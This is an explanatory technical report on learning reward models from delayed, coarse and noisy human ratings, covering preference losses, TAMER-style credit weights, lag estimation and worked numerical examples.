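# Learning reward models from delayed, noisy and coarsely timed human ratings

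## What a human rating tells a reward model, and how it can mislead

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an AI system's behaviour. Developers fit it to a collection of human ratings, then train the system to act in ways that earn high predicted ratings. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful answer to a question. It also saves labour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged it far too expensive for a person to reward every action of a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They used a reward model instead to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

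In such a set-up, the ratings are the main evidence of what people want, but they are imperfect. They arrive after the behaviour, often cover a long stretch of it, and are sometimes mistaken.

### Steps, segments, trajectories and policies

This report uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called the *agent*, by trial, error and reward. At each moment the agent is in a *state*, which is everything about its situation that matters for what comes next, and it takes an *action*. A state and the action taken in it make a *step*, the smallest unit that a reward model scores. A *segment* is a run of consecutive steps that receives one rating, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps from the start of an attempt to its end. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and training changes this rule. A *rating* here means any human judgement of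 behaviour: a button press, a score, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two pieces of behaviour.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a segment was a video clip of one to two seconds. Contractors watched two clips and said which they preferred, which took them three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the policy kept training against the current reward model, which was repeatedly refitted to all the comparisons collected so far.

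*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, treats the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. But raters seldom judge single tokens. In the usual arrangement, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the complete response gets one score, as if the whole text were a single action. The reward model is then a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the finished text into one number.

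### Two ways to fit a reward model

Where raters give scores, developers can use regression. Write $h_i$ for the $i$-th rating, $x_i$ for the behaviour it concerns and $\hat r(x_i)$ for the model's prediction. Training makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i \big(h_i - \hat r(x_i)\big)^2$$

If a rater gives an answer 4 points out of 5 and the model predicts 2.5, this rating adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the loss, and the next update raises the prediction. Regression uses the size of each judgement, but it treats a given score as meaning the same thing from every rater. If one person's 4 means the same as another person's 3, the same answer can receive both scores, and no single prediction can match both.

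Comparisons supply no number to aim at. For these the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two reward scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the predicted rewards of all steps in segment A, and $R_B$ the same for segment B. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

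and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\sum \big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if she chose B. Christiano and colleagues set $\mu$ to one half for a tie and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this loss as the standard framework.

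Suppose a reward model gives the three steps of clip A the scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the three steps of clip B the scores 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. The totals are 1.0 and 0.0, so the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. If the rater does choose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. Training then pushes every step score in A up and every step score in B down. The gradient for each score has size 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. All three steps in A get the same push because the loss depends only on their sum, so the model cannot learn from this comparison whether the rater chose A for its first step alone.

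Suppose the rater meant A but clicked on B. The loss is 1.31 and the push is 0.73 in the wrong direction, nearly three times as strong as the push from the correct label. The higher the probability the model already gives to the option the rater meant, the stronger the push from a single wrong label. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a *flip rate* (the probability, written ε, that a two-way label is reversed) of 5%.

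The predicted probability that a rater prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Adding the same constant to both totals therefore leaves the probability unchanged, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A constant added to every *step* cancels only if the two segments are equally long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, the calibration of its probabilities, and the behaviour it produces downstream.

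It is not settled which loss works better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected comparisons for a dataset of language-model responses that already had scores, so that both methods could learn from the same responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the two sets of labels on a range of models and found that regression did much better, though its lead was much smaller for the stronger models. That lead may simply come from having more training data, because the comparison set leaves out pairs that the annotators could not tell apart. Wang and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods.

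### Late, too broad, or wrong

Both losses assume that a rating belongs to the behaviour it is paired with in the data, and that the rater meant to give it. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner trains it with a phone app that accepts one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per room and files it under the room the robot is currently in. The robot knocks over a plant in the hall. The owner finds the plant a few minutes later, when the robot is already cleaning the kitchen. In her annoyance she presses thumbs-up by mistake, and the app files it under the kitchen.

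This press has three faults. First, it is late, so the app files it under the kitchen instead of the hall. The time between a behaviour and the rating it caused is the *lag*, and attributing a rating to the wrong step or segment is a *timing error*. Second, the press covers too many steps. Even if the app filed it under the hall, it would apply to ten minutes of cleaning, of which only a few seconds were bad. Third, it is wrong, since the owner would have taken it back after a moment's reflection. Ratings that differ from what the rater would say on careful reflection are *label noise*.

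Each problem needs a different fix. To correct for the lag, the developer needs to know how long owners take to respond, and can then match the press to the robot's time in the hall. To find the few bad seconds within that time, the developer needs other evidence, such as ratings of rooms where the robot did much the same but no plant fell. To handle a slip of the thumb, the developer can ask the owner again or use a loss that accounts for some share of presses being reversed.

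Nor does more data cure all three. If slips are random and the flip rate is well under one half, a large number of ratings outvotes them. Lag is different, because it errs in the same direction every time. If owners always respond one room too late, the kitchen collects the hall's complaints, and a thousand further presses only make the reward model more certain that the robot cleans kitchens badly. With ratings that are too broad, it depends on how much the rooms vary. If plants fall only in rooms where the robot also cleans under a sofa, no number of room ratings will separate the two. (An owner who grows stricter over the months causes yet another trouble, *drift*, a change over time in the standard by which a rater judges the same behaviour.)

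### Two credit problems

*Credit assignment* means deciding which steps a rating is about and how much of the rating to assign to each. Papers use the term for two questions that are easy to confuse.

The human credit problem is working out which behaviour a teacher meant to rate. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the difficulty to the time a teacher needs to assess what she sees and respond, which leaves the agent uncertain about which steps she had in mind.

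The credit problem in reinforcement learning is to work out which past action caused an outcome. A program that learns chess from results alone receives only a win or a loss at the end of the game, and has to infer which of its moves led to it. The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models. Zhang cites a software-engineering set-up in which an agent's run averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and a final verdict of success or failure gives little information about which of them mattered.

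We can ask a rater what she meant, and she usually knows, but perhaps nobody knows why the chess program lost. To find out, we would go back to an earlier position, play a different move and compare the results. Zhang defines causal credit in much the same way, as the expected difference in final reward when one action replaces another from the same restored state.

A good judge considers an action's long-term effects herself, so the learner only has to work out which action she rated. If a chess coach says "bad" one second after the twelfth move, she has already worked out that the move will lose the game, and the program only has to decide whether she meant the twelfth move or the eleventh. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a training method on this observation called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They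 claimed that the credit problem of reinforcement learning is "no longer present with an attentive human trainer", because the trainer considers the long-term effects of an action and responds within a short window after it. Her rating therefore labels recent steps directly, and the agent can take the action with the highest predicted rating without planning ahead.

It is still unclear which steps within that window a person is rating, and this is harder to work out in faster tasks. In Knox and Stone's experience, trainers can label individual steps when they are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. Their Tetris agent made less than one move per second and needed no correction for delay. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, a new action came about every 150 milliseconds, so TAMER spread each rating over recent steps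 according to an assumed distribution of human delays.

The Tetris agents, trained by nine people, cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with four published learning programs, which they list as clearing about 5 lines at most by that point, although the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands after some 3,000 games. A variant of one program cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but it could no longer do so by the fifth, and its developers rejected it. The comparison is good evidence that human ratings speed up early learning, but weaker evidence that trainers foresee distant consequences, since much of the harm from a bad move in Tetris is immediately visible on the board.

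*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that TAMER avoids the reinforcement-learning problem only by assuming that the trainer looks ahead. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) observes that TAMER's ratings can be read as examples of $Q^*(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A trainer who rates only the immediate effect supplies a different quantity, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) concludes that TAMER then learns a bad policy. For example, if a robot can reach its goal only by crossing mud and the trainer marks down every muddy step, the robot learns to stay where it is.

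The agent could instead add up predicted ratings over the future, as in VI-TAMER, a variant that *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes. But the agent must then solve a reinforcement-learning problem again, and if the trainer's ratings already account for future consequences, it counts those consequences twice.

Knox and Stone named two further cases for later work: behaviour that is sometimes hidden from the trainer, and behaviour whose results come late. A person who asks a chatbot for investment advice cannot judge the advice within seconds, however attentive she is. Trainers also lose attention over time. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) calls human feedback "only trivially delayed" but acknowledges that trainers tire and misjudge. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of the field,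 Poole and Lee (2021) say only that human feedback can present a less severe credit assignment problem than a sparse, delayed reward, and the evidence supports little more than that.

### Late ratings, late observations and late actions

Engineers also use "delay" in two senses unrelated to ratings, observation delay and action delay. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. Under an observation delay of $k$ steps, the agent at time $t$ sees the state from time $t-k$. Under an action delay of $k$ steps, an action chosen at time $t$ takes effect at $t+k$. Under a reward delay, the agent receives the reward for an action some steps later. Real systems can have any of these delays. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement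 Learning*, mention a robot vehicle with slow brakes and recommender systems that may wait weeks to learn whether a user liked an item.

Delayed observations and delayed actions make it harder for an agent to act well, even after training. The usual remedy is to have the policy choose each action based on the last state it observed and all the actions it has chosen since. If the delay is constant, this restores an ordinary learning problem, but the number of possible combinations of state and actions grows exponentially with the delay. Delayed rewards don't hinder the agent while it acts. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, states that they usually slow learning without affecting final performance.

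The thesis calls a delay *anonymous* if the agent does not learn how long it was and so cannot tell which step produced the reward. The delay before a button press is normally anonymous, so the reassurance about final performance no longer holds. If a developer assigns presses to the wrong steps, the reward model learns a preference that nobody has, and the policy trained on it keeps that preference long after the last rating.

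## How late ratings arrive and how the lag is measured

Developers of agents have mostly estimated how long people take to press a button by borrowing a figure from general studies of reaction time or picking one that seemed reasonable, and some of their figures are several times larger than others. More careful methods exist in emotion recognition, where people rate a video while it plays and researchers then have to align the ratings with the footage.

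### Seeing, judging and pressing

Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, define a rater's delay as the time she needs to sense an event, understand it and report a label. The lag is then a sum:

$$L = T_{\text{see}} + T_{\text{judge}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

Suppose a robot arm brushes against a glass. The viewer might need 0.2 seconds to see the contact, 0.5 seconds to decide whether it matters and 0.3 seconds to press the button, so the rating comes one second late. The viewer would notice a loud crash sooner and take longer to judge a borderline case. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner didn't find her plant on the floor until minutes later, and studies of reaction time don't measure that extra delay before she saw what had happened.

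The sum varies from one press to the next, and its distribution is skewed towards long delays. Nobody responds much faster than a fifth of a second, but doubt or distraction can make a response much slower. As evidence, Knox and Stone's paper on TAMER reproduces a page from a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley. Hockley timed people as they searched for an item, either on a display or in a list they had memorised. He modelled each response time as the sum of a normally distributed part with mean μ and an exponentially distributed part with mean τ, which produces a long tail of slow responses. The average response time is μ + τ.

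More items slowed both searches. In the display search, mostly μ grew, so the whole distribution moved later. In the memory search, mostly τ grew, so the fastest responses came about as early as before while the slow ones became slower. If rating a robot resembles the display search, a developer can handle a harder task by assuming a longer fixed lag. A fixed lag won't work if rating resembles the memory search, because a harder task would then delay the slow ratings more than the quick ones.

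Knox and Stone illustrate the skewed shape with a gamma distribution of shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 seconds. It peaks at 0.28 seconds, has a mean of 0.56 seconds and puts about 13% of ratings later than one second. It also puts about 16% before 0.2 seconds, which Knox and Stone rule out elsewhere, so anyone using the curve would have to cut off its start or shift it later. But Hockley's subjects were answering a question that had just appeared on a screen. A trainer watching a robot has to notice without a prompt that there is something to rate, which probably takes longer.

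### The lags that developers assume

The minimum lag of 0.2 seconds is the only timing figure that Knox and Stone explicitly support with Hockley's data. For Mountain Car, they assumed that lags were uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which leaves out the long tail of slower responses.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended the method to agents that learn from raw game images, and trained one to play the Atari game Bowling. They also used a flat window, but it runs from 0.2 to 4 seconds. About nine-tenths of that range lies beyond the longest delay that the Mountain Car setting allows. They note that many other distributions are possible.

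*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed time shift instead of a window. Trainers hover a mouse over a scale, which gives a rating at every moment, and the software shifts all the ratings back in time. The shift is 2 seconds for a version of Bowling and 1 second for two navigation games, one about finding treasure in a maze and the other about catching an opponent. The developers chose these values after trying the games themselves, then used them for 50 people who had no experience of the tasks.

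Researchers who label emotions make similar guesses. Sousa, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing CALMED*, asked parents to watch recordings of their autistic children and click a button whenever the child's emotional state changed. They recorded each change as happening one second before the click. They call this delay "empirically defined" but describe no measurement. Their dataset divides time into windows of 0.2 seconds, so if a parent took two seconds to click each time, the first five windows after each change carry the wrong label.

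| System or dataset | Task | Assumed lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Fast tasks in general | Never under 0.2 s | Hockley's response times |
| TAMER | Mountain Car | 0.2 to 0.6 s, all equally likely | No measurement of its trainers |
| Deep TAMER | Atari Bowling | 0.2 to 4 s, all equally likely | A choice among many distributions |
| GUIDE | Bowling | 2 s | Trial runs by its developers |
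| GUIDE | Two navigation games | 1 s | Trial runs by its developers |
| Deep TAMER, as retrained for GUIDE | Two navigation games | 0.2 to 1 s | Shortened from the original window |
| CALMED | Parents labelling video | 1 s | "Empirically defined" |

Different tasks may call for different lags, and Bowling gives a trainer more time to wait and see than Mountain Car does. But the last two GUIDE settings in the table are for the same games. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with Deep TAMER for comparison, using a window that ends at 1 second, which is also the lag they set for their own method. If people took 1 second to respond, nearly all of that window covers behaviour that came too late to have caused the rating. Clicking a button may be quicker than moving a mouse along a scale, in which case both settings could be right. If it isn't quicker, part of GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER in these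 games could come from better timing.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption when ratings arrive continuously, though they acknowledge that the delay varies across people and environments. Researchers have to measure the lag to find out how much error a constant delay introduces.

### Finding the shift that fits best

In continuous emotion annotation, a rater watches or listens to a recording and moves a cursor to show how the speaker seems to feel. The usual scales are *arousal*, from calm to excited, and *valence*, from negative to positive. Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues report in *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) that the cursor can trail the emotion by more than three seconds.

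The simplest way to estimate the lag is to try several values. Suppose a robot works for 12 seconds and bumps into something at seconds 1, 4, 5 and 9. Its owner presses "bad" at seconds 3, 6, 8 and 11. The developer moves all the presses earlier by the same number of seconds, counts how many now match a bump, then tries a different number.

| Shift | Presses now fall on seconds | Matches | Mutual information |
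|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3, 6, 8, 11 | 0 | 0.25 bits |
| 1 s | 2, 5, 7, 10 | 1 | 0.02 bits |
| 2 s | 1, 4, 6, 9 | 3 | 0.26 bits |
| 3 s | 3, 5, 8 (one falls before the start) | 1 | 0.02 bits |
| 4 s | 2, 4, 7 (one falls before the start) | 1 | 0.00 bits |

A shift of two seconds gives the most matches, three out of four. It misplaces the fourth press because the owner took three seconds to react to the bump at second 5. The correction assigns her press to second 6, when the robot did nothing wrong.

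The last column gives *mutual information*, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another. Let $x$ stand for whether a bump occurred in a given second and $y$ for whether a shifted press falls on it. Then

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where each $p$ is a share of the seconds for which both signals are available. If bumps and presses were unrelated, the fraction would be 1 everywhere and the sum would be zero. Unlike a count of matches, this measure also works when the two signals use different units, such as loudness and a cursor position.

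Mutual information increases with any dependence, including a negative one. At zero shift, no press lines up with a bump, which is informative, so the score of 0.25 bits almost equals the score at the correct shift. A longer recording would normally remove this accidental pattern, unless the robot bumped into something exactly every four seconds, in which case shifts of two and six seconds would fit about equally well.

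According to Khorram and colleagues, Mariooryad and Busso chose the delay that maximised the mutual information between events in the speech and the raters' emotion traces. Correcting for this delay improved accuracy by a relative 7% on SEMAINE, a collection of emotionally coloured conversations.

Other teams pick the shift at which a trained model predicts the ratings best. The usual score is the *concordance correlation coefficient*:

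$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + d^2}$$

Here $y$ is the series of ratings, $\hat y$ the series of predictions, Cov their covariance, Var the variance of each series, and $d$ the difference between their means. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for uncorrelated series. Predictions that rise and fall at the right moments still score lower if they are too high or too low overall.

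Khorram and colleagues tried shifts from 0 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.4, training a new network for each. They used two public datasets, RECOLA, which has French speakers working together remotely, and SEWA, from which they took German video calls about a commercial. Predictions improved up to a shift of 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence. For valence, every shift between 2 and 3.2 seconds worked equally well. Khorram and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of search on data from a 2015 competition and chose 4 seconds for arousal and 2 for valence.

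These figures reflect the model used to measure the lag as well as raters' reaction times. Khorram and colleagues' test network processed two seconds of speech at once, which lets it correct for some of the lag by itself, and a different network might do best with a different shift. This matters little for training a reward model, since the developer wants whatever shift gives the best predictions, but the figures are not measures of human reaction time that other systems can reuse.

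Measuring the lag is usually harder for a reward model than in the toy case, where the developer knew in advance that the owner disliked bumps. The developer usually has only the ratings, so there is no list of events to align the presses with. The developer can create some events on purpose, or learn the preference and the lag together.

### Planting events at known times

In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can recognise laughter from sound, from video or only from both. Their 48 annotators watched or listened to clips of about seven seconds, recorded at a networking event, and held down a key for as long as they thought a given person was laughing. The average laugh lasted 1.14 seconds, so with an uncorrected lag of one second, the key press would overlap it for only 0.14 seconds.

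The researchers therefore hid the same six calibration clips in every annotator's session, two in each condition. They had marked beforehand exactly when each laugh began and ended. They calculated each annotator's average delay by comparing those times with her key presses, then shifted all of her labels earlier by that amount.

This method measures each rater's lag on the task itself and takes a few minutes at most. A robot developer could do the same by having the arm knock over a cup at recorded times. The main weakness is that people recognise obvious events, such as a clear laugh or a falling cup, sooner than doubtful ones, so calibrating with obvious events will tend to underestimate the lag on subtle behaviour.

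An average over six clips is also a rough estimate. If one person's delay varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the average of six independent delays is uncertain by about 0.12 seconds. A single correction per annotator also misses any differences in delay between conditions. With only video, annotators agreed with each other far less (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, against 0.82 for sound alone, where 1 is perfect agreement) and felt less sure of their answers, and they may well have been slower too.

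### Learning the lag along with the ratings

Khorram and colleagues built a network that estimates the delay while it learns to predict emotion. The first part predicts emotion from speech, and the second delays this prediction by τ seconds to line it up with the late ratings. Training compares the delayed prediction with the ratings, and each update adjusts both the prediction and τ.

The difficulty is that a plain delay is not a smooth function that gradient descent can work with. Khorram and colleagues replaced it with a smooth filter $h$ centred on τ:

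$$\hat y(t) = \int F(u)\,h(t-u-\tau)\,du$$

where $F(u)$ is the prediction for moment $u$. The filter blurs the prediction slightly and moves it later, and a small change in τ now produces a small change in the error. The blur does little harm because the raters' traces move slowly anyway.

They tested a version with a single delay by training it 20 times in each of four settings, starting from random delays of up to 20 seconds. Most runs ended with delays between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, in line with the exhaustive search. But the share varied from 80% for arousal in RECOLA to 45% for valence, and the rest got stuck at delays outside that range. In early trials, delays that started out negative, as if raters had responded before the speech, tended to turn positive during training, which is a good sign that the method picks up real lag.

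The full version has several delays. It makes up to 32 separate predictions $F_m$, each with its own delay $\tau_m$, and blends them with weights $w_m$ that depend on the sound at each moment:

$$\hat y(t) = \sum_m w_m(t)\,F_m(t-\tau_m), \qquad \sum_m w_m(t) = 1$$

The rating delay can be short for laughter and long for quiet speech. Khorram and colleagues found that good performance required at least 8 delays for arousal and 16 for valence, and concluded that one constant delay is not enough.

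According to Vargas-Quiros and colleagues, Mariooryad and Busso had found, by contrast, that shifting all ratings in time by a constant usually worked as well as their own more elaborate method.

The evidence for using many delays is limited because a network with 16 delays also blends 16 predictions, which could itself make it more accurate even if all the delays were equal. The paper's main comparison doesn't separate these two effects, because the earlier network it uses as a baseline has no explicit delay. Compared with this baseline, the new network raised the CCC for valence from 0.42 to 0.48 on RECOLA and from 0.34 to 0.43 on SEWA, with smaller gains for arousal. On the SEWA test set, another team's network, which handled delay only implicitly, did slightly better than the new one (0.42 against 0.41 for arousal, and 0.41 against 0.38 for valence), though it used different sound features.

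A developer should therefore start with a constant shift, preferably measured for each rater, and add variable delays only if they improve predictions on ratings held back from training. The timing errors that a constant shift leaves matter more in faster tasks. An error of half a second hardly matters for a mood that lasts a minute, but in Mountain Car it moves a rating by more than three actions.

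### Differences between people, tasks and signals

Lag differs from person to person, and Khorram and colleagues cite age and concentration among the causes. Zhang and colleagues tested participants' reflexes by having them click as soon as a screen turned from yellow to green, and found that people with quicker reflexes trained better agents at the chasing game. They suggest that faster ratings came closer in time to the behaviour being rated. If so, fitting the shift to each person should narrow the gap between agents trained by slower and faster raters, but they used the same shift for everyone. Their statistics call for caution because they report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between overall test ranking and agent performance, and a Pearson correlation cannot exceed 1.

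The lag also depends on what people are rating. Khorram and colleagues varied the longest delay their network could start from. Over all speech in SEWA, predictions kept improving until the limit reached 7.5 seconds. For laughter, they became considerably worse once the limit passed 2.5 seconds for arousal and 1.5 seconds for valence. The researchers think listeners recognise laughter sooner than other expressions of feeling. A higher limit also let the network draw on a longer stretch of speech, so the 7.5-second figure doesn't mean that anyone took that long to respond.

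Differences in reaction time would cause errors in a reward model trained on ratings that are all shifted by the same amount. If people react to a crash within a second but need three to notice that a robot is being careless, shifting every rating back by two seconds places the crash ratings too early and the carelessness ratings too late.

### Brain signals instead of buttons

Some researchers try to shorten the lag by measuring brain activity instead of waiting for a button press. When a person sees a mistake, her brain produces an *error-related potential*, a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. The response is involuntary, so the lag no longer includes the time needed to choose and make a movement, but it still includes the time needed to see the event and recognise it as a mistake.

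Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used such brain signals to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A small neural network estimated from each stretch of the recording the probability $p$ that the person had perceived an error. The arm received a reward of $1-p$, combined with ordinary rewards for events such as success or a collision. If the network estimated an 80% chance of an error, the brain signal contributed 0.2.

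Arms trained this way did better than arms that received only sparse rewards, and Kim reports that they performed about as well as arms trained with a detailed reward function written by hand. The signals came from 12 people, and for some of them the network detected errors only slightly better than chance. Brain signals therefore provide ratings sooner and without effort, but those ratings are more often wrong.

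The experiment did not test timing under real conditions, because Kim replayed recordings of 12 people watching a different robot in an earlier study, in segments already aligned with events. In live use, the software would have to determine which movement of the arm had caused each response. It would also miss any mistake the person did not notice at the time, such as a plant knocked over in an empty hall.

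## Assigning a late rating to the steps that caused it

After estimating the lag, a developer still has to decide which steps each rating should count towards. Because the lag varies, a rating usually has several steps as possible causes, and most methods divide the rating among them. Each step's share of the rating is its *credit weight*.

### From a delay distribution to credit weights

Suppose a trainer presses a button at time $t_h$, and step $i$ lasted from $a_i$ to $b_i$. If her lag was $L$, she was reacting to something that happened at $t_h - L$. That moment falls within step $i$ if the lag was between $t_h - b_i$ and $t_h - a_i$. The probability of such a lag is the area under the delay distribution $f$ between these two values:

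$$c_i = P(t_h-b_i \le L \le t_h-a_i) = \int_{t_h-b_i}^{t_h-a_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For the step still in progress when she presses, $b_i$ is the time of the press, so the lower limit is zero.

Knox and Stone used this calculation in TAMER. They assume that each rating targets a single step, so $c_i$ is the probability that step $i$ was the target, and the weights of all candidate steps sum to 1. They accept that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the weights spread each rating over recent steps anyway. Poole and Lee note that the calculation also needs an accurate delay distribution.

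Suppose a robot carries a box in time steps of 0.5 seconds. It drops the box during step 4, which lasts from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, and its trainer presses "bad" at 2.8 seconds, when the robot is already in step 6. Her lag was between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds if she was reacting to step 5, and between 0.8 and 1.3 seconds if she was reacting to step 4.

If all lags from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds are equally likely and no others occur, as TAMER assumed for Mountain Car, the window is 0.4 seconds long. Step 5 covers 0.3 seconds of it and gets a weight of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Step 6 covers the remaining 0.1 seconds and gets 0.25. Step 4 gets no weight because the assumed distribution excludes a lag of 0.8 seconds.

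The table repeats the calculation for other lags that developers have assumed. It also includes Knox and Stone's skewed curve, cut off below 0.2 seconds.

| Assumed lag | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (drop) | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 s, uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 to 1 s, uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
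| Skewed, mostly under 1 s | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 4 s, uniform | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Exactly 1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 2 s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the fixed shift of one second identifies the right step. A shift of two seconds assigns the whole press to step 2, when the robot was carrying the box well. The windows spread the press over several steps, but none gives step 4 more than a quarter of it, and the two that reach back no more than 1 second give most of it to the harmless step 5. The widest window gives the drop the same weight as the other four steps before step 6. Its weights add up to 0.68 because the rest of the window lies before the robot started. To make them add up to 1, the developer has to divide each by 0.68, which gives steps 1 to 5 a weight of 0.19 each.

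The formula also uses only timing. It treats every moment as equally likely to provoke a rating, although people are surely more likely to press "bad" after a crash than after half a second of steady carrying. Suppose a drop is ten times as likely as any other step to provoke this press. With the window from 0.2 to 1 second, the probability that the trainer meant the drop at step 4 rises from 0.25 to 0.77. But this adjustment requires knowing in advance which events people dislike, and a developer who knew that would have less need for a reward model.

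### TAMER's algorithm, line by line

TAMER describes each step by a list of numbers called *features*, such as the position and speed of a car. Write $\phi_i$ for the features of step $i$. The reward model multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient and adds up the results, so its prediction is $\hat r_i = \theta \cdot \phi_i$, where $\theta$ is the list of coefficients. All coefficients start at zero. At every step, the program then runs through the same loop:

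1. Read the clock and collect any rating $h$ that the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there is no rating, skip to line 6.
3. Calculate the credit weight $c_i$ of each recent step, and use the weights to blend the features of these steps into one list: $\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i \phi_i$.
4. Subtract the model's prediction for this blend from the rating: $e = h - \theta\cdot\bar\phi$.
5. Adjust the coefficients to reduce the error: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, e\, \bar\phi$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
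6. Observe the new state, predict the rating for every available action, and choose the action with the highest prediction.
7. Take that action, add its features to the history, delete steps that are too old to have caused a future rating, and wait for the next step.

Line 2 means that silence doesn't count as a rating of zero. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may have looked away, or stopped rating because she was satisfied. In slow tasks such as Tetris, the program assigns the whole rating to the previous step, which simplifies lines 3 to 5.

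In line 6, the agent never tries an action at random. Knox and Stone found this sufficient because a good trainer marks down every bad action until its prediction falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. Assigning ratings to the right steps therefore matters more. If the "bad" for a dropped box goes to the step after the drop, the prediction for the action that caused the drop doesn't fall, so the rating doesn't lead the robot to try anything else.

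### Two losses that use the same weights

Lines 3 to 5 make the *weighted sum of the predictions* match the rating. The loss for one press is

$$L_{\text{TAMER}} = \Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat r_i\Big)^2$$

Deep TAMER calculates the weights in the same way but uses them differently. Warnell and colleagues compare the rating with the prediction for each step separately and use the credit weight to decide how much each error matters:

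$$L_{\text{Deep}} = \sum_i c_i\,\big(h - \hat r_i\big)^2$$

This loss is zero only if every step with a positive weight has a prediction equal to the full rating.

In the dropped-box example, the window runs from 0.2 to 1 second. "Bad" counts as −1, each step has its own score starting at zero, and training repeats on this one press until the model fits it. With TAMER's loss, the harmless step 5 gets the worst score, −1.33, while step 4 ends at −0.53 and step 6 at −0.27. The weighted sum of the three scores is −1. With Deep TAMER's loss, all three steps end at −1.

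The situation is different with more ratings. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for carrying a box and −1 for dropping it, and each rating is equally likely to be about either of the last two steps. Half of her ratings come after two steps of carrying, and these are all +1. The other half come after one step of carrying and one drop, so they are +1 or −1 equally often and average zero.

TAMER's loss is smallest when carrying scores 1 and the average of carrying and dropping is 0, so dropping must score −1. Both scores are correct. Deep TAMER's loss is smallest when each step's score equals the weighted average of all the ratings it shared in, which is 0.67 for carrying and 0 for dropping. The difference between the two scores is therefore 0.67 instead of 2, and more ratings of the same kind will not restore it.

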